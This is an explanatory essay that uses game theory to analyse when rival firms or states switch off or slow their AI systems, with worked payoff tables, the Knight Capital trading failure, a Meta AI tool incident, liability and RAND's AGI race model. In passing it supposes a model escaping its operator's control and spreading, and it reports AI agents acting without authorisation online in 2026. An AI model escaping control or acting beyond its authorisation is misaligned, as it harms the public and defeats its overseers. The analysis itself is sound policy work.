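# Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or chicken: how rivals decide whether to switch off AI

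## The three games and the decision to switch off

A firm or state that runs an AI system (its operator) can usually switch the system off. An operator without rivals decides by comparing the system's value while it runs with the harm it expects the system to cause. If a rival runs a similar system, an operator that switches off its own gives up the benefits and may lose customers, revenue or military advantage to the rival, whose system still endangers both sides. Each operator's best choice can then depend on what the other will do.

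Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Three of its standard models describe rivals who would both gain from mutual restraint but may fail to achieve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by running its system whatever the other does, though both would rather both stop than both run. In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to run if the other runs. In chicken, each side prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. Political scientists have applied these models to arms control, trade and the environment. As Fearon summarises their theory, different issues may have different strategic structures, and the structure shapes the problem states have to overcome.

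Most published models of AI rivalry deal with whether to pause development, which means to stop building stronger systems while existing ones keep running. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), for example, models two countries choosing how fast to build an AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks. Switching off a running system involves different payoffs. The operator loses a benefit it already has, whereas a developer that pauses loses a chance at a future one, and the operator can often switch the system back on the next day. The method for telling one game from another is the same for both decisions.

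### Payoffs and best choices

Take two operators in identical positions. Each must choose between running and switching off without knowing what the other will choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one operator, everything counted. It depends on four quantities:

- v, the value an operator gets from running its system
- a, the advantage that passes from an operator that is off to a rival that runs
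- H1, the harm each side expects when one system runs
- H2, the harm each side expects when both run

Expected harm means size times probability, so H1 = 8 could stand for a 10 percent chance of losing 80 or a 1 percent chance of losing 800. The harm reaches both operators no matter whose system causes it. Both systems off counts as 0, and the other payoffs are gains or losses from there:

| Payoff to one operator | Rival off | Rival running |
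|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | −a − H1 |
| Running | v + a − H1 | v − H2 |

When both operators run their systems, a cancels out because neither gains on the other. This is an illustration, and the figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic short. Real operators would have to estimate all four quantities, and their estimates would probably be poor.

The operator's private stake, k, is v + a. If the rival's system is off, switching off too brings 0 and running brings v + a − H1, so running is better when k is greater than H1. If the rival's system is running, switching off brings −a − H1 and running brings v − H2, so running is better when k is greater than H2 − H1, the extra harm a second running system adds.

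The operator therefore compares the same private stake, k, with two different harms, H1 and H2 − H1. If k exceeds both, running is dominant in the strict sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), meaning that the operator is better off running whatever its rival does. If k is below both, switching off is dominant. If k is below H1 but above H2 − H1, the operator wants to match its rival, and the game is an assurance game. If k is above H1 but below H2 − H1, the operator wants to do the opposite of its rival, and the game is chicken.

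One more comparison matters when running is dominant: does each operator prefer both systems off to both running? It does if H2 is greater than v, and then the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If v is greater than H2, both sides would rather that both run, and there is nothing for an agreement to achieve. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this deadlock. (In an assurance game or chicken the question is already settled, since a k below either harm puts v below H2 as well.)

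Game theorists use dominance to identify an operator's best choice and the Nash equilibrium to identify which joint outcomes will last. In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Zagare and Slantchev define a Nash equilibrium as a pair of choices from which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Such an outcome is self-enforcing, meaning it needs no outside penalty to sustain it, but it can still be bad for everyone.

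### The same operators in three games

Fix v at 4 and a at 2, so that k is 6, and vary only the harms.

Let the harm from one running system (H1) be 3 and the harm from two (H2) be 6. Each operator's private stake in running is 6, which exceeds the harm of 3 that its system adds whether or not the other runs, so running is dominant. An operator that runs alone gets 3, and one that is off alone gets −5. If both run, each gets −2, whereas each would get 0 if both were off. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual shutdown is not self-enforcing in it because either operator can go from 0 to 3 by restarting. Only a penalty of more than 3 for restarting would remove that incentive, and someone has to be able to impose it.

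Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where mathematicians were studying military strategy. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, added the story to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both had kept silent. Abraham and colleagues, like many writers, also credit Tucker with the name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its first appearance in print to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

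Now let H1 be 8 and H2 be 10. One running system causes most of the harm, and a second adds only 2. If its rival is off, an operator does better to stay off (0 against −2). If its rival is running, it does better to run too (−6 against −10). This is the assurance game. Mutual shutdown is self-enforcing, because once both are off, neither gains by restarting. Mutual running is self-enforcing too. Two operators can get stuck at −6 each, even though both prefer 0, because neither can do better by stopping alone.

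The assurance game's older name is the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourses*. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats lightly and the others go hungry. *Stag hunt*, an encyclopedia article, also lists "coordination game" and "trust dilemma" as names for the game or its variants. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to states. Mutual disarmament takes the place of the stag, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed while others are armed. Oye points out that the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the story to show why states cannot realise their common interests under anarchy, while Rousseau had meant it to show that people could cooperate for as long as a passing need lasted.

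Last, let H1 be 2 and H2 be 10. One running system is a tolerable risk, and the second adds 8. An operator gets 4 if it runs alone, −4 if only its rival runs, and −6 if both run. Each operator should therefore do the opposite of what it expects its rival to do. This is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Mutual shutdown is not self-enforcing here either, because each operator can raise its payoff from 0 to 4 by restarting while the other stays off.

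Chicken has two equilibria in which one operator runs and the other stops, and each operator wants to be the one that runs. Zagare and Slantchev also count a third, in which both sides choose at random. With these payoffs, each operator would run with probability 2/3, which makes running and stopping worth the same to its rival. Both systems would then be running 4 times in 9, and both would be off once in 9. Mutual compromise is not an equilibrium, which bothered Cold War strategists who thought the two superpowers were playing this game, because the superpowers had not collided.

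Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic work on this kind of bargaining, answered with the "threat that leaves something to chance". Each side held back because even a minor challenge might start an escalation that nobody could control. In the shutdown model, a real chance that running alone will lead to the worst outcome raises H1, the harm from one running system. Once H1 exceeds k, the operator no longer wants to run against a rival that has stopped. Glenn Snyder's work of 1971 helped make chicken a standard model of crises between states. In W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, the winner of the game is the driver whose bluster or reputation convinces the other that she is more willing to risk a crash.

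If v and a stay the same, other levels of harm produce the two games in which rivalry poses no puzzle. The table lists them with the three above.

| H1 | H2 | Both off | Run alone | Both run | Off alone | Game | Is mutual shutdown self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | −2 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma | No |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | −2 | −6 | −10 | Assurance game | Yes, and so is mutual running |
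| 2 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −6 | −4 | Chicken | No |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −3 | Deadlock | No, and neither side wants it |
| 8 | 16 | 0 | −2 | −12 | −10 | Stopping is dominant | Yes, whatever the rival does |

### Where the harm comes from

The assurance game and chicken in this table have the same total harm (H2 = 10) but differ in how much of it a single running system causes (H1). With H2 held at 10, the game is chicken when H1 is below 4, a prisoner's dilemma when H1 is between 4 and 6, and an assurance game when H1 is above 6. The game tends toward assurance when one running system causes most of the harm, because running alone creates most of the danger and stopping alone removes little of it. It tends toward chicken when the second system adds most of the harm, because each operator can tolerate one running system and would like it to be its own.

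If a model escaped its operator's control and spread, it would do most of its damage alone, and a second escaped model could add only a limited amount. By contrast, two automated trading or cyber-defence systems might be harmless on their own but dangerous together because they react to each other.

If the harms add up, so that H2 is twice H1, neither the assurance game nor chicken can arise. Each system then adds the same harm, and the stake k is either above or below it, so each operator has a dominant choice. A rival's conduct changes an operator's best choice only when the second system does more or less damage than the first would do alone. Most arguments about racing and restraint leave out this fact about the technology and focus on the size of the danger, which doesn't by itself determine whether a rival's conduct matters.

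Making it more dangerous for both AIs to run does not reliably lead rivals to switch off. Suppose H2 rises from 6 to 10 in the prisoner's dilemma, while H1 stays at 3. Running alone still brings 3 and being off alone still brings −5, but both running now brings −6. Since that is worse than being off alone, the game becomes chicken. Jervis describes the same shift among states: if the costs of conflict rise until mutual non-cooperation is both sides' last choice, each will try to make the other back down. If H1 also rises, to 8, the game becomes an assurance game instead.

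The private stake matters just as much. If a rises from 2 to 5 in the assurance game and both harms stay the same, k becomes 9, which is more than H1, so running is dominant. Both operators still prefer both off to both running by the same margin, 0 against −6, but their agreement is no longer self-enforcing, purely because the race between them got tighter. A rise in v, as an operator comes to depend on its system, can have the same effect and can eventually turn the game into deadlock.

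This result fits Jervis's general advice for encouraging cooperation, which is to reduce what a state gains by exploiting another and what it loses by being exploited. In the shutdown model, both depend on *a*, the advantage of running alone, so anything that narrows that advantage reduces both the gain and the loss.

### How much trust an assurance game needs

An operator in an assurance game has to guess what its rival will do, and Jervis notes that a state in this position must weigh its options by the probability that the other side cooperates. If the rival stops with probability p, and H1 is 8 and H2 is 10, stopping brings 0 when the rival stops and −10 when it runs, for an average of −10 + 10p. Running brings −2 when the rival stops and −6 when it runs, for an average of −6 + 4p. Stopping is better on average only when 6p > 4, so p must be greater than 2/3.

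An operator that thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of stopping should therefore still keep running. Game theorists call mutual running the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to make either choice. Here running averages −4 against such a rival and stopping averages −5, so running is safer, even though both operators would do better if both stopped.

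For any assurance game in this model, the required probability is (k + H1 − H2) divided by (2H1 − H2). It falls below one half when H2 is more than twice k. If a rises from 2 to 3, the required probability rises from 2/3 to 5/6. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day. He is likely to chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions a good deal. An operator that fears it could not survive a month in which only its rival runs AI is in a similar position.

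Oye seems to go too far in claiming that, in a game played once, the chance of cooperation depends only on the order of the payoffs and not on the distances between them. The claim holds for a prisoner's dilemma, where an operator's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. In an assurance game, the best choice depends on what the rival does, so an unsure operator has to estimate how likely the rival is to switch off. The distances between the payoffs then determine how high that likelihood must be for switching off to be the operator's better choice.

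In chicken, unlike in the assurance game, an operator that expects its rival to stop has a reason to keep running. With H1 at 2 and H2 at 10, stopping is better only if the operator puts the chance of its rival stopping below 1/3. An announcement that would reassure a rival in an assurance game could tempt the same rival to keep running in chicken, so an operator that misreads the game may send the wrong signal.

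Jervis lists several reasons to doubt that a rival will choose the outcome it likes best. The rival may not understand the situation, may lack self-control, or may suspect some third party. Voicing the doubt makes it worse, because the other side then has grounds to expect defection. Even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors. Sometimes decision-makers don't even consider the good outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border. Its writer compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, and found the balance of advantage in favour of building, without mentioning the possibility that neither would build.

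The rival may also be playing a different game, and one operator with a dominant reason to run is enough to prevent a mutual shutdown that the other would have kept without any penalty. Keep the harms at 8 and 10, and suppose one operator values running at 7 instead of 4. Running is then dominant for that operator, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the other stops, and −3 instead of −10 if the other runs. The other operator still has the preferences of an assurance game and would stay off if its rival did. But it can work out that its rival will run, so it runs too. They end up with −3 and −6, when both could have had 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma.

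When both operators have assurance preferences, the main thing they lack is verification, a way to see whether the other has switched off. Jervis makes this case for inspection between states that are each ready to cooperate if they expect the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, an operator would run its AI even if a perfect inspection report showed that its rival's was off. Changing that requires enforcement, a penalty for operators that don't switch off.

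### Halting more than once

So far each operator has chosen only once, but Flood and Dresher's own trial of the prisoner's dilemma was repeated. In January 1950, according to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993), they had two players play a somewhat lopsided version of the game 100 times for pennies. At the Nash equilibrium, one player would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. Steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar, respectively. They earned 40 and 65 cents, far from the equilibrium and well short of full cooperation.

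Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people do not tend to play equilibrium strategies. In *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the theory. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, disagreed. In comments that Flood printed, he argued that 100 rounds between the same two people amount to one long game in which each can react to the other. A player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. If neither player knows when the game will end, two players who do this are in equilibrium. One pair of colleagues playing for pennies is weak evidence, but Roth reports that the pattern has since appeared many times.

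Switching off a system is often repeatable in this sense, because either operator can restart. Oye argues that the prospect of further rounds helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, since a player who defects now loses the other's cooperation later. In chicken, that prospect may hurt cooperation, because a driver can refuse to swerve now to build a reputation that makes others swerve next time. Answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection can help in all three games, provided each side can reliably tell whether the other has cooperated.

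Oye adds the condition that one round must not change the payoffs of the next, and gives surprise attack as a case that fails it. An AI halt also fails it if a few weeks of running alone would put the rival permanently ahead, or if the harm is irreversible. If an operator would lose little by being off alone, it doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. It can switch off, watch, and restart if the rival keeps running. Jervis makes this point about states that can withstand being cheated for a while, and adds that breaking one large exchange into many small ones has a similar effect. An operator of a system in use can do that by halting one function or one region at a time.

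Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the problems scholars use them to explain. Oye advises scholars who see conflict to look first for deadlock, and those who see cooperation to look first for harmony, his term for cases in which nobody gains by defecting. Two operators that both keep risky systems running may be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, may lack trust in an assurance game, or may each think v is greater than H2, and their conduct looks the same in all three cases. An operator that halts its system may have no confidence in its rival and halt only because it expects to lose more by running than its private stake is worth.

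## Knight Capital in 2012: when stopping alone is the best move

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a fault in an automated trading system was costing Knight Capital about $10 million a minute. The brokerage, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had reason to switch the system off without a promise from its competitors or an order from a regulator. It still took about 45 minutes to do so and lost more than $460 million, about four times its profit for the previous year.

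The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the loss to a botched software update. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and it had not retested Power Peg since.

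When the market opened, orders carrying the marker reached the eighth server, which failed to detect when it had bought or sold enough and kept sending out smaller orders. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own.

The router followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data, so its failure shows little about how modern AI goes wrong. It is more useful for studying the incentive to stop, which depends on who gains and who loses while a system runs. Knight bore most of the loss and was the only firm that could end it. Some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. Knight's rivals stayed open, and City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that Knight had to send clients to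 them to complete their orders. In the payoff model, this lost business is *a*, the advantage that passes to a rival.

### When the operator bears the loss

Unlike the shared harms H1 and H2, a loss that falls only on the operator of the running system reduces v, the value of running.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with v at 4, a at 2, H1 at 3 and H2 at 6, and suppose a fault starts to cost the operator 5. Then v drops to −1 and the private stake, k, drops from 6 to 1. The operator's payoffs become:

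| Payoff to the operator with the fault | Rival off | Rival running |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | −5 |
| Running | −2 | −7 |

Stopping is now better in both columns. If both systems have the fault, both operators switch off without an agreement, and neither needs to trust or inspect the other. If only one system has it, its operator still stops, because stopping brings −5 and running would bring −7. The rival keeps running and earns 3.

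A smaller loss can also make stopping dominant. With these harms, v only has to fall below 1, so any private loss over 3 is enough, even if the system still makes a small profit. Knight's losses, however, were so much bigger than the business it stood to lose to rivals that k was negative, and an operator with a negative k does best to stop even if its system does no shared harm.

### Why the halt came late

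Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any trading. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring tool did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

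So the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because those servers then began running Power Peg as well. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever their cause.

In the payoff model, the more damage a fault would do, the less sure an operator needs to be before it halts. Let q be the operator's estimate of the probability that its system has the fault. If a healthy system is worth 4 and the fault would subtract 5, the expected value of running is 4 − 5q. Stopping becomes dominant when this falls below 1, which happens when q is above 60 percent, so the operator could reasonably investigate first. If the fault would subtract 100, the expected value is 4 − 100q, and stopping is dominant once q is above 3 percent. Knight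 faced a fault of the second kind, so its staff had enough reason to stop once they knew the router might well be to blame, even if they had not yet identified the faulty component.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The firm knew how to build an automatic cut-off, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they reached a loss limit. It had also suffered a smaller loss, of nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011, when leftover test data got into live trading. Knight fixed the system involved but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

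Staff may also hesitate because they expect to be blamed for stopping. The SEC did not report that this happened at Knight, but the router normally carried 1 percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. An employee who disconnected it over a false alarm would have interrupted customers' orders, and everyone would have known who did it, whereas nobody would have seen the loss that a timely disconnection prevented. Stopping can therefore be dominant for the firm while waiting is safer for the employee. A written rule or an automatic cut-off helps because it takes the decision, and the blame, away from that employee.

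Meta was quicker to halt an AI tool in 2026, though slow to discover the problem. The company had expanded AI customer support across Facebook and Instagram in March, according to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. On 31 May it discovered that outsiders were using one such tool, meant for people locked out of Instagram, to take over other people's accounts. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company says that it disabled the tool the same day and would repair the faulty identity check before relaunching it. Meta maintains that the bug was in separate code and that the AI tool itself worked as intended. It still took the whole tool out of service before repairing the bug, whereas Knight attempted a repair first.

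By then the takeovers had been going on for six weeks. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the start at 17 April and the number of people affected at 20,225, which Meta treats as an upper bound. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, some takeovers were reportedly continuing even as Instagram began to notify users. The difference from Knight is probably due in part to the fact that Knight's losses showed up in its own accounts within minutes, while Meta's users were harmed before the company was. No rival can restore access to an Instagram account, so the halt also put Meta at little competitive disadvantage, and a was close to zero.

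### How much of the harm has to come back

A catastrophic AI system would do most of its damage to people other than its operator. Whether the operator then has Knight's reason to stop depends on how much of that damage it has to bear, which depends partly on rules. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks that morning but, as City AM reports, cancelled trades in only six. If it had cancelled all of them, the traders who had gained at Knight's expense would have had to give their gains back, and Knight would have had much less reason to hurry. In a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said that clear rules on which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty. The official penalty mattered much less. Knight paid $12 million in a settlement that the SEC (2013) announced, less than 3 percent of what the errors had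 already cost it.

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm done to others, can move harm back to the operator where a market does not. Let E be the expected harm that one running system does to everyone except its operator, including the rival, and let s be the share of it that the operator must pay. In the prisoner's dilemma above, k exceeds the harm the operator itself suffers from its own system by 3 (6 against 3). The harms add up in that game, so this gap is the same whether or not the rival runs. Any compensation the operator receives for its rival's system also arrives either way. Stopping becomes dominant when s times E is greater than 3:

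| Expected harm to others from one system (E) | Share the operator must pay before stopping is dominant |
|---|---|
| 3 (the rival's harm only) | Even 100 percent only makes it indifferent |
| 6 | More than 50 percent |
| 12 | More than 25 percent |
| 30 | More than 10 percent |
| 300 | More than 1 percent |

The more harm a system does to outsiders, the smaller the share of it the operator has to bear before it will stop, but an operator can only pay what it has. Suppose E is 30 because there is a 10 percent chance of doing 300 of damage. A firm with assets of 200 can pay most of that, and that prospect is enough to make it stop. Now suppose E is 30 because there is a 1 percent chance of doing 3,000 of damage. The same firm can lose at most 200, so its expected payment is at most 2, and running remains dominant even if the law makes it liable for everything. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.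 Liability therefore works best on harms that are fairly likely and of moderate size, and worst on rare catastrophes.

Knight came close to this limit when it lost $460 million. Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and a group of firms that included its rival Getco bailed it out, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco and Knight merged in 2013. If the router had kept trading for another few hours, Knight's creditors and trading partners would have borne much of the further loss, and Knight's owners would have had little left to protect by stopping.

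Insurance can raise the sum available, up to the policy limit. Its effect on the decision to halt depends on the premium. If the premium falls when the operator switches off, the operator saves money by stopping, before anything has gone wrong. If the premium stays the same, insurance again shields the operator from the cost of the harm, which makes running more attractive. To charge by risk, an insurer must also estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and it has no past claims to base the estimate on.

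When AI causes small and frequent harms, the businesses using it already bear some of the cost. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. But the incentive to switch off an AI depends on who pays. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading agent that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip, and says users are responsible for such mistakes. That gives a user good reason to switch off one agent, but gives much less reason to act to the supplier, which may be able to stop every copy.

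Large legal bills are possible too. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reports a $17 billion settlement between Meta and US states in 2026 over protecting minors online, not AI. Even that payment would cover only 1.7 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a share of 1.7 percent makes stopping dominant only if the expected harm to others is nearly 30 times the operator's private stake. An operator may also pay nothing. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the two companies paused some training after their AI agents acted without authorisation on the internet in 2026. But the critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, complained that the US government had opened no investigation and ordered no recall.

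The fear of losing customers does not reliably push a company to switch off a risky system. Customers have less reason to leave a service that endangers strangers than one that harms them. They also leave when a service is switched off, as Knight's clients did, so the same fear can keep a risky system running.

Liability also has to apply to both operators. Suppose one country makes its AI firm pay enough for stopping to be dominant, and the rival's country does not. The liable firm switches off and the rival keeps running. Compared with both running without liability, the liable firm's payoff falls from −2 to −5 and the rival's rises from −2 to 3. People outside the two firms are safer with one system off. But a government that cares mainly about its own firm's position has a reason to wait until the other country adopts the same law, which puts the two governments in much the same position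 as the firms were. Liability is even harder to impose on states that run AI systems themselves, because few courts can make a state pay for harm it does abroad.

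## RAND's 2025 model: the prisoner's dilemma and enforcement

Since liability seldom reaches states, a state that holds back must rely mostly on its rival to do the same. Abraham and colleagues at RAND model two countries in that position, with the United States and China in mind. Both are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI. Each chooses between a baseline path and an accelerated one, which gains speed by moving resources away from reducing risk. Neither path involves pausing development or switching off a system in use, but the calculations about enforcement are much the same.

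### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In the model, exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives A, which covers military advantage, new markets and all other gains from winning. The other country receives B, the smaller benefit of adopting the technology later. If both accelerate or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, when AGI arrives, whichever country wins. This harm covers accidents, misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

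| Payoff to one country | Rival on baseline | Rival accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival is on baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also imposes a loss of c on both countries. If the rival is already accelerating, the gain is the same and there is no further loss, because the rival has already imposed c on both. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will therefore always accelerate too.

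If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, accelerating is the dominant strategy and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Shared cost | Accelerate alone | Both on baseline | Both accelerate | Baseline alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
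| c = 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| c = 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 |

When c is 1, a country can raise its payoff from 6 to 6.6 by accelerating while its rival holds back, so both accelerate and each gets 5. When c is 3, accelerating alone lowers a country's payoff by 1.4, so mutual restraint is self-enforcing. Mutual acceleration is also self-enforcing, and a country does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 53 percent likely to do the same. Some writers argue that a race to superintelligence already has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma.

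Like a higher c, a higher B or x can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With c at 1, this happens if B rises above 5, for example because the winner credibly promises to share the benefits, or if x rises above 0.375, because haste helps less than the countries thought.

In this model, the prisoner's dilemma arises only when the danger is moderate. It requires c to be less than half the gap between the two prizes, so both countries still expect to gain when both race. If c is 7, each gets −1 from a mutual race, but the game is then an assurance game, and they race only because holding back alone would bring −2.6.

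*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes countries racing in what it calls the "suicide region", where leading is an expected loss but still better than following. The paper concludes that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. RAND's payoffs support that conclusion for c = 1 but not for c = 7, where an agreement would only have to change what each country expects the other to do. Because leading beats following, a country will race if its rival does, but an agreement depends on whether it would also race against a rival that holds back.

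### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the two countries have agreed to stay on baseline and c is 1. Cheating brings an extra 0.6, so the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed 0.6 to deter it.

| Chance of detecting a cheat | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 5% | 12 |

A penalty of 6 would cancel everything a country expects to gain from mutual restraint. A penalty of 12 is more than the whole prize for winning, and probably nothing short of war would impose it.

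Someone also has to impose the penalty. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control, unlike domestic regulation, has no outside actor to force compliance, so states generally rely on reciprocity. Here, that means the rival accelerates too. If the rival finds out in time to make the race even again, the cheat's payoff falls from 6.6 to 5, a penalty of 1.6. To deter cheating, the chance of timely detection must then exceed 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5 percent. The threat is believable because carrying it out raises the cheated country's own payoff from 3.4 to 5.

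Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzes a similar agreement and includes the cost of monitoring. A leader and a follower both pause their research on stronger AI and continue their safety research. In Gan's example, each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the rival doesn't respond, and 1 in an open race. The rival can punish cheating only by restarting its own research on stronger AI. Cheating gains 0.7 if it goes unanswered, but getting caught reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1, so a 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough to deter it.

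In one sense, a 32 percent chance of detection is too easy a standard, because a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That chance deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a rival worried about miscalculation would want better odds. By Gan's formula, limiting a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause takes six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

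The agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time, because the stock of AI chips keeps growing during a pause and a follower that cheats later catches up faster. In Gan's calibration, catching up takes 12 months at the start and 5.7 months after two years, though the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The monitoring needed to deter cheating roughly doubles, and after month 18.9 it costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. These dates depend on chosen inputs and are not forecasts. But the mechanism seems sound, and it means that a penalty large enough to deter cheating at signing may later be too small.

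The chance of detecting a hidden AI project depends largely on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that a secret data centre equivalent to 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would be difficult to conceal, though inspectors could not rule one out. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace most of the rest, according to the paper, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) finds that every halting plan it covers needs substantial control over computing power, through tracking chips, monitoring data centres or restricting manufacture. It concludes that even if governments wanted a halt, it would be difficult without earlier work on these controls.

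### Retaliation in a race that can end

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, and r is the probability that a round passes without it. After a round without AGI, each country receives an interim return from the progress made so far: m if both are on baseline, n if both accelerate, and g if it accelerates alone.

If each country must commit to one path until AGI arrives, neither can retaliate. With c at 1, restraint then lasts only if it also has a higher payoff in the rounds before AGI. m must exceed g by about 0.07 per round when r = 0.9, and by 0.6 when r = 0.5.

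If they can react, each may adopt the strategy that Nash described for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, known as grim trigger, and answer any acceleration by accelerating for good. Cheating doesn't pay if

c + (m − n) × r/(1 − r) > (1 − r)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + r(g − n)

The left side is what the cheat loses by making the shared cost certain and by getting n instead of m in every remaining round before AGI, of which there are r/(1 − r) on average. The right side is what it gains. Its better odds of winning count only if AGI arrives in the first round, before the rival reacts. If AGI doesn't arrive then, the cheat gets g instead of n for that round because it accelerated alone.

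Without the interim returns, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − r) × 1.6, so when c = 1, r must exceed 0.375. This is the same 37.5 percent as before, and for the same reason, which is that retaliation works only if it comes before the race is over. Later punishment is a weak threat in a contest that could end at any moment, because a country that wins during the round in which it cheats never faces that punishment.

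A round here is the time a rival needs to notice and respond. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, r stays above 0.375 for response times of up to 19 months. If the chance is 20 percent a month, the limit is a little over 4 months. Inspectors who work at the same speed therefore deter less as AGI comes closer.

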